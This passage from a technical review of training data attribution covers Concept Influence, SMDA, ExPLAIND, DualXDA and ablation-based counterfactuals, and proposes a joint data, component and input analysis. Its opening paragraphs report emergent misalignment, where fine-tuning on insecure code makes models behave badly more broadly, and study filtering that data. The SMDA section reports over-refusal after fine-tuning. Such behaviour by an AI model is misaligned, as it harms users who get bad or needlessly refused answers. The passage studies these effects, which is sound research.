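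Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on fine-tuning data that causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, also behaves badly in other areas. They filtered four datasets, each with half its examples harmless, and retrained models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the unwanted traits, and Concept Influence did this better than the ordinary influence function. Models trained on only the top-scoring insecure code had an "evil" score about ten times that of models trained on the full dataset.

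Measuring only how strongly each example activated the direction was 20 times faster. This sometimes failed when the harmful data didn't resemble the test prompts, as with wrong answers to maths problems. But it gave the best result on a real conversation dataset, where training on the safest 5% produced the same instruction-following score as training on the full dataset and lowered the "evil" score from about 2.3 to 0.8.

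These tests measured the model's behaviour, not its activation along v. They are good evidence that the scores are useful for filtering data, but only indirect evidence that the scores predict changes in the internal feature.

### Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) traces training data to the relationship between many features and a behaviour. Its method, SMDA, fits a regression that predicts whether Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct will refuse a request, then estimates how each fine-tuning example would change the regression's coefficients.

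The inputs to the regression are 75 SAE features from one layer. Habibi and colleagues chose those with noticeably different average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, and a language model gave each a descriptive label. The target is the log-probability of "I can't", which begins about 88% of the model's refusals. If X is the table of activations and Y the list of log-probabilities, the coefficients are:

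W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This is ridge regression, in which λ penalises large coefficients and I is the identity matrix. Habibi and colleagues then simulate one training step on each of 200 examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones. Each step can change W by altering the features' activations (ΔX) or the chance of refusal (ΔY).

With one prompt and one feature, an activation of 2, a log-probability of −5 and λ = 1 give a coefficient of −10/5 = −2. A training step that raises the log-probability to −4.5 raises the coefficient by 0.2, while one that raises the activation to 2.1 raises it by about 0.06. For a feature that responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups, both types of training example changed the activations by similar amounts. The refusals raised the log-probability more, so they had a larger effect on the feature's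 coefficient.

Some training examples affected unrelated features. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about murdering a warthog pushed a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as one would expect. It also pushed a feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and a feature for copyright requests towards compliance.

The regression describes the model only roughly. Its accuracy on new prompts was 69.6% for a mix of harmful and harmless requests, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. On a balanced set of harmful requests that the model either refused or answered, it was 63.9%, compared with 50% for guessing.

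The coefficients also don't predict the effects of ablations. Unlike COAR and ContextCite, SMDA fits its regression to activations that vary naturally between prompts, so correlated features can receive misleading coefficients. In five of the six regressions, the largest positive coefficient belonged to a feature that was more active on prompts the model was less likely to refuse. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to the feature offsetting others in the regression.

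As a preliminary test, they removed examples that seemed to affect mainly the wrong features and fine-tuned again. They used a language model to judge responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Share of refusals that were appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.850 | 74% | 95% |
| All 200 examples | 0.795 | 97% | 72% |
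| Automatic removal | 0.800 | 96% | 73% |
| Removal after human review | 0.840 | 96% | 77% |

Removing flagged examples after human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points (nine of 200 responses) compared with training on all the examples. Removing them automatically added only one correct response. The original model was still the most accurate, although it refused fewer harmful requests. The experiment used one random seed and did not test removing the same number of examples at random, and the prompts used to select examples overlapped with those used to test the models. The gain could therefore come from the smaller dataset, its different balance of examples or the reviewers' judgement, as well as from SMDA's scores.

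### How strong are the retraining tests?

The studies that retrained language models tested different consequences of their scores.

| Scores | Largest language models retrained | What the researchers changed | What they measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | 160 million parameters | Deleted or duplicated top sequences | The heads and in-context learning |
| MDA, as part of a curriculum | 1.485 billion | Moved selected text to the start | Prediction of held-out text |
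| Susceptibilities | 3 million | Reweighted tokens | The heads |
| Concept Influence | 8 billion | Kept or removed top examples | Behaviour |
| SMDA | 3 billion | Removed flagged examples | Refusals |

The tests of MDA and susceptibilities are the most direct, because they changed the data and then measured the component itself. The MDA test has better controls, which use random and matched sequences. Much like the top-k drop, both tests check whether highly ranked data changes a head in the expected direction. They don't measure how accurately the scores predict the size of the change.

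Researchers could compute a linear datamodeling score (LDS) for components by retraining a small Pythia model on random subsets of its data and measuring the same head each time. They would then compare the head's strength in each run with the sum of the attribution scores for the examples in that subset. They would need to measure the head while it is still forming, because if it ended up equally strong in every run, there would be almost no variation to predict.

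## Can one analysis cover data, components and inputs together?

Mechanistic Data Attribution (MDA) connects training examples to an attention head, but it doesn't show how much the head or the prompt matters to a particular prediction. Three other methods combine the kinds of attribution differently. ExPLAIND divides a prediction among training examples and parameters, while DualXDA divides a prediction among training examples and parts of the input. Ablation Based Counterfactuals builds a model so that ablating some of its parts also removes a chosen piece of training data.

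### Dividing a prediction among examples and parameters

A trained model's output equals its output before training plus every change that training made to it. *ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2026) splits those changes by training step, parameter and training example, and proves that the split is exact for AdamW, a widely used training algorithm. AdamW moves each parameter according to a running average of recent gradients, scaled by their typical size, and also shrinks each parameter slightly at every step (weight decay).

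The decomposition is:

final output = initial output + the sum of (slope × movement) + the effect of weight decay

The sum covers every combination of a step, a parameter and a training example. The movement is how far that example shifted that parameter in that step. The slope is the average derivative of the output with respect to the parameter along the straight line from its old value to its new one.

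Suppose the output is θ² and one training step moves θ from 1 to 3. The average slope is 4 and θ moves by 2, so the product is 8, which is exactly the change in the output from 1 to 9. If one example caused 1.5 of the movement and another caused 0.5, they get credits of 6 and 2. TracIn would use the slope at the start of the step, which is 2, and estimate a total change of 4. Integrated gradients also averages the slope, but along a path that fades in an input instead of one that follows the parameters through training.

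An example can keep changing parameters after the step that uses it, because the running average still includes the example's gradient. The theorem attributes these later changes to the example too. The scaling factor also depends on all the examples, but Eichin and colleagues take it as given and do not divide it among them.

The influence tensor is a large table of all the products, with separate axes for steps, parameters, training examples, test examples and outputs. Summing over steps and parameters gives a score for each training example, and summing over steps and examples gives one for each parameter. Adding the parameter scores within a layer gives a score for the layer. Keeping the steps separate shows when in training each contribution arose. The same decomposition works for a loss, a margin or an activation inside the network.

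The full tensor is usually too large to store. With a million parameters, 1,000 steps and 10,000 training examples, it would have 10^13 entries for a single output. Researchers who only want layer scores can add up the examples' gradients first, which gives the same totals with much less computation.

To check the theorem, Eichin and colleagues added up the scores for three small networks and compared the totals with the networks' predictions. When they estimated each average slope from 10 points, the totals gave the same answer as the network 99.7% of the time for photos of cats and dogs and 99.8% for handwritten digits, but only 74.8% for a transformer trained on arithmetic. With 100 points, all three reached 100%. This confirms that the scores add up, but it doesn't test whether they predict the effect of a removal.

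### Scores that add up and still mispredict

The scores break the actual training run into additive contributions. A counterfactual prediction is about a different run, in which some examples are removed and the rest might move the parameters differently.

In the toy case, a model with output u + v trains on examples a, b and c, in that order. Both parameters start at 0. Example a raises the output to 2. Example b carries the same information as a, so no error remains and neither parameter changes. Example c then raises v by 1.

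| Training example | Credit through u | Credit through v | Example's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Parameter's score | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The scores sum to the output of 3 in both directions. But if we remove a and retrain, b moves the parameters instead, and the output is still 3. The score of 2 for a therefore correctly describes what a did but does not predict the effect of removing it.

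The parameter scores are more accurate here. Setting u to zero in the finished model lowers the output by 1.5, as its score predicts, because v can't adjust to compensate without further training. But each score measures only how much training changed the output through that parameter. If u had started at 0.4 and risen to 1.9, its score would still be 1.5, but zeroing it would lower the output by 1.9. In a real network, interactions between parameters can also make a parameter's score differ from the effect of zeroing it.

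Eichin and colleagues ranked the parameters of their digit classifier by score, kept the highest and set the rest to zero, leaving the output layer intact. With between 70% and 99% of the parameters removed, the network was about as accurate as one pruned by an established method that retrains after each round of removals. Its outputs were also closer to those of the original network, but this is less impressive than the accuracy because retraining can move the other network's outputs away from the original's. The test shows that the ranking of parameters is useful, but it does not show that the scores predict the size of each effect.

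For training data, the measure was the linear datamodeling score (LDS). On the photos of cats and dogs, ExPLAIND scored 0.06 and TracIn and TRAK each scored 0.05, so all three were close to useless. On the digits, ExPLAIND did about as well as TracIn and worse than TRAK, except when retraining left out only 0.1% of the data, when it did best.

Eichin and colleagues warn that their scores are not causal, and note that LDS concerns the average training run while their scores describe a single run. Fixing the seed would remove that mismatch, but the prediction would still fail in the toy case, where nothing is random. MAGIC, which also explains a single run, predicts the effects of small removals well because it calculates how the later training steps would change.

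### Grokking and EuroLLM

An exact record of one run can still help us study how that run unfolded. Eichin and colleagues applied theirs to grokking, in which a model first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly starts getting new ones right. Their transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. By step 800, it had almost memorised the 4,000 training sums but still got nearly all new sums wrong. By step 1,939, it got every test sum right.

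Nanda and colleagues had earlier divided this process into memorisation, the formation of a general solution, and a cleanup in which weight decay removes what the model had memorised. The influence scores suggest a different account of the last phase. The decoder, the layer that converts internal values into an answer, had the most influence during memorisation. The middle layers then built a general representation of the numbers, and finally the decoder and the input layer adjusted to fit it.

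Two interventions support this account. The first copied the finished model's attention layer and first MLP layer into new models whose other layers were random. These models generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. Copying the attention layer alone had the same effect. The second moved the finished model's outer layers into earlier versions of the model, which raised accuracy by more than 15%. Both interventions are stronger evidence than the scores that led to them, because they changed a model and measured the result.

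Early in training, the influence of each training sum on each test sum through the decoder showed no clear pattern. After memorisation, it began to rise and fall regularly with the difference between the two sums' answers, as one would expect if the model had arranged the numbers in a circle.

The method's largest test was on EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. Only 37 saved versions from the first phase of its training were available. For each one, Eichin and colleagues simulated a single update on a newly sampled batch of text and decomposed the resulting change in loss. The scores reproduced that change to within about 0.01%, and analyzing each version took about 15 minutes on one processor.

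Until about step 60,000, most of the improvement came through MLP layers, first those near the input and later those near the output. After that, attention layers and the middle of the network became relatively more important. The researchers suggest that the model first built representations and then learned to combine information across the text. They did not test this by intervening, and their 37 simulated updates are a small sample of the training between the saved versions.

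### Which parts of which training images?

ExPLAIND does not score parts of the input. *DualXDA* (Yolcu, Weckbecker and colleagues, 2024) instead combines data attribution with input attribution. It replaces only the last layer of a trained network with a support vector machine, a classifier that depends on a limited number of training examples.

If hᵢ is the list of values that the network computes for training image i just before the last layer, and h is the same list for the test image, then:

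score of training image i = λᵢ × (hᵢ · h)

The weight λᵢ comes from fitting the support vector machine and differs between classes. The scores sum to the new classifier's output, which approximates the network's. Suppose λᵢ is 0.1, hᵢ is (2, 1) and h is (1, 3). The score is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from the first value and 0.3 from the second.

Layer-wise relevance propagation then carries these amounts back through the network, dividing them at each layer so that the total stays roughly the same. Doing this once for the test image and once for the training image produces a pair of heatmaps showing which parts of the two images account for the score.

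In one example, a network correctly recognised a wolf, although an ordinary heatmap marked the wolf's face as evidence against "wolf". The paired heatmaps offered a possible explanation by showing that some training images of wolves with similar snouts supported the prediction, but several images of foxes with similar eyes and snouts opposed it.

*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) illustrates the same aim with a zebra. Input attribution may highlight the stripes without showing whether the model learned them from zebras or something else, while data attribution may identify a training image without showing which part of it mattered.

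Yolcu and colleagues tested the link between data and inputs by erasing parts of a handwritten 2. Of the five training images with the highest scores, three had a top arc like the test digit's and two did not. Erasing the arc lowered the scores of the three by about 67% and those of the other two by about 51%. Erasing the base lowered them by about 60% and 70%, respectively. The differences go in the direction the heatmaps suggested, but they are modest and come from a single digit. Yolcu and colleagues recalculated the scores without retraining, so the test shows that the two kinds of score are consistent with each other, but not that either predicts the effect of a removal.

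The data scores on their own have better support. In a comparison of nine methods on animal photos, they had the third-highest LDS and were thousands of times faster to compute than influence functions. Yolcu and colleagues also prove that, for most examples, a score equals the rate at which the support vector machine's output changes as the example's weight falls. In that restricted setting, the same scores are both an additive decomposition and an influence function. But the calculation holds all of the network except the last layer fixed. If a training image helped the network learn to recognise snouts, its score leaves that out and includes only its effect on the last layer.

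### Letting ablation stand in for retraining

Both of these methods analyse an existing model. Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, instead build a model in which ablating components removes the influence of training data. They work with diffusion models, which create images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Their model is an ensemble that averages the outputs of separate diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. Ablating every model that was trained on an image removes that image's influence.

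This works only if the remaining members still cover all the other data. With four members, for example, each data source could go to a different pair, which allows six sources. Ablating members 1 and 2 removes the influence of the source that only they used. Every other source went to member 3, member 4 or both, so it still has some influence. With 22 members and 11 for each source, the same scheme could handle 705,432 sources. Otherwise, we would have to retrain a model for each source.

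An ablated ensemble differs from a retrained one. Removing one source usually disables half of the members, so the output may change because the ensemble is smaller and has seen less of the other data. To see how much this matters, Dai and Gifford also trained ordinary diffusion models on 384 small images, leaving out one image each time. They generated 1,024 new images with each approach. For each new image, they compared the eight training images whose removal changed it most with the eight that looked most like it.

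The list of images from ablation shared at least one image with the list from visual similarity 272 times, and the list from retraining did so 283 times, compared with about 159 expected by chance. These similar counts are only indirect evidence that ablation and retraining agree with each other, since they could have picked different images. A faster version of the method, which estimates the ablations from derivatives, matched visual similarity 838 times, so it seems to measure something different.

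Because ablation is much faster than retraining, Dai and Gifford could remove every source in turn and record the largest change in a generated image. They did this for 23 ensembles, with training sets of 256 to 162,770 images. The largest change shrank as the training set grew. The most influential image usually resembled the generated one when the training set was small, but often did not when it was large. With large training sets, removing an image that looked almost identical to the output could leave the output practically unchanged.

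Some outputs did not depend on any single source, meaning a group of about 300 training digits. In an ensemble that generated digits in pure black and white, 14 of 3,731 images stayed identical in every pixel no matter which source the researchers removed. Only about two of the ensemble's 20 members were trained on each source, so the ablations were milder than usual and unchanged outputs were more likely.

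Dai and Gifford call such images unattributable and suggest that these images could fall outside copyright rules that depend on access to a particular work. But they removed only one source at a time. An image, like the output in the toy case, may depend heavily on a group of similar works even if it depends on none of them individually. This probably becomes more common as datasets grow, because larger datasets contain more examples that can replace one another.

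### A joint output function

We can study all three kinds of element together by extending the output function to f(D, C, I). To compute it, we train a model on the examples in D, ablate every component outside C, and run the result on an input that contains only the parts in I. Data attribution varies D and keeps C and I complete. Component attribution varies only C, and input attribution varies only I. The joint function also covers removing more than one kind of element at once.

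The following use of this function is a proposal, not an experimental result. None of the three methods above measures the function, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* describes comparatively little research on integrating even data and input attribution.

Suppose a language model's margin on a prompt is 5. Training without a certain group of texts lowers it to 3, and so does ablating a certain attention head. The texts might matter only because they formed the head, or the texts and the head might contribute separately. Both explanations fit the results of the separate removals, but they predict different margins when the texts and the head are both removed.

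| What we remove | The texts act only through the head | The texts and the head contribute separately |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| The texts | 3 | 3 |
| The head | 3 | 3 |
| The texts and the head | 3 | 1 |

The useful comparison is between the last two rows, which give the effect of removing the texts when the head is already ablated. If the texts act only through the head, this effect is 0. If they contribute separately, it is 2. We can also express the difference as an interaction:

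interaction = f(all) − f(no texts) − f(no head) + f(neither)

This is 5 − 3 − 3 + 3 = 2 in the first case and 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0 in the second. It can't be calculated from separate scores for data and components, because the texts and the head each score 2 in both cases.

An effect of 0 could also mean that the texts formed a later layer that uses the head's output, rather than the head itself. Ablating the head would then make that layer useless, so removing the texts as well would change nothing. To distinguish the two explanations, one could copy the original head into the model trained without the texts, much as Eichin and colleagues moved layers between models. The margin should return to 5 if the missing texts had formed the head, and stay at 3 if they had formed the later layer. However, the copied head may not work with the rest of the new model, so a margin that stayed at 3 would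 be weaker evidence than one that returned to 5.

An effect above 0 can arise even if the texts act through the same kind of head as the ablated one. When the head is ablated, backup heads may make up for part of the loss, and the same texts may have helped to form those backup heads. Removing the texts would then lower the margin further.

The input adds a third factor. Suppose the head copies a name from one sentence of the prompt. If the texts matter only because they taught the head to do this, the margin should be 5 when the texts, head and sentence are all present and 3 when one or more are missing. If each instead contributes 2 independently, the margin should be 1 when any two are removed and −1 when all three are removed.

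Measuring all eight combinations requires only two trained models, one trained with the texts and one without. Each model processes the prompt four times, so adding components and inputs to a data attribution experiment takes little extra computation. Adding data to an experiment on components and inputs takes more, because every new set of texts requires another training run. With 100 trained models and 1,000 ablations of each, researchers would have 100,000 measurements but only 100 training sets from which to learn the data scores. It would be more practical to use existing attribution methods to find a few promising texts, heads and sentences, and then measure their combinations directly.

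### Finding the same head after retraining

The most serious obstacle is that a retrained model may have no counterpart to the original head, or may have one in a different place. Suppose the texts and the head contribute separately, so that removing both should give a margin of 1. But in the model trained without the texts, a different head performs the original head's function. Ablating the head at the original position then has no effect, and the margin stays at 3. The four results are 5, 3, 3 and 3, the same as we would expect if the texts acted only through the head.

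Fixing the random seed, as in the single-model setting, removes one cause of this problem. Dai and Gifford did something similar in their retraining test. They gave every model the same starting parameters and batches, and replaced the missing image with a black one so that the other images stayed in the same batches. They compared only the images that the models generated, so the test does not show whether the internal components stayed in place.

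Even with a fixed seed, removing training data can change which head performs a function, as seemed to happen in the MDA experiments. Small differences can also grow during training if the procedure is not smooth, and a shared starting point guarantees less as more data is removed.

One solution is to define the head by its function instead of its position. For an induction head, researchers could ablate every head whose prefix-matching score is above 0.3 in the model they are testing. If a different head performs the function in that model, this rule will ablate it, and the margin will correctly fall to 1. If no induction head could form without the texts, there will be nothing to ablate, and the margin will correctly stay at 3. The rule requires knowing the head's function in advance, and the result may depend on the cutoff, so it would be worth trying several.

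Before removing any data, researchers could also check the rule by training several models on the full dataset with different seeds. Ablating the heads that the rule selects should lower the margin by about 2 in each model. If the drop varies widely, a difference between models trained with and without the texts could be due to chance, so the experiment would need several runs for each training set.
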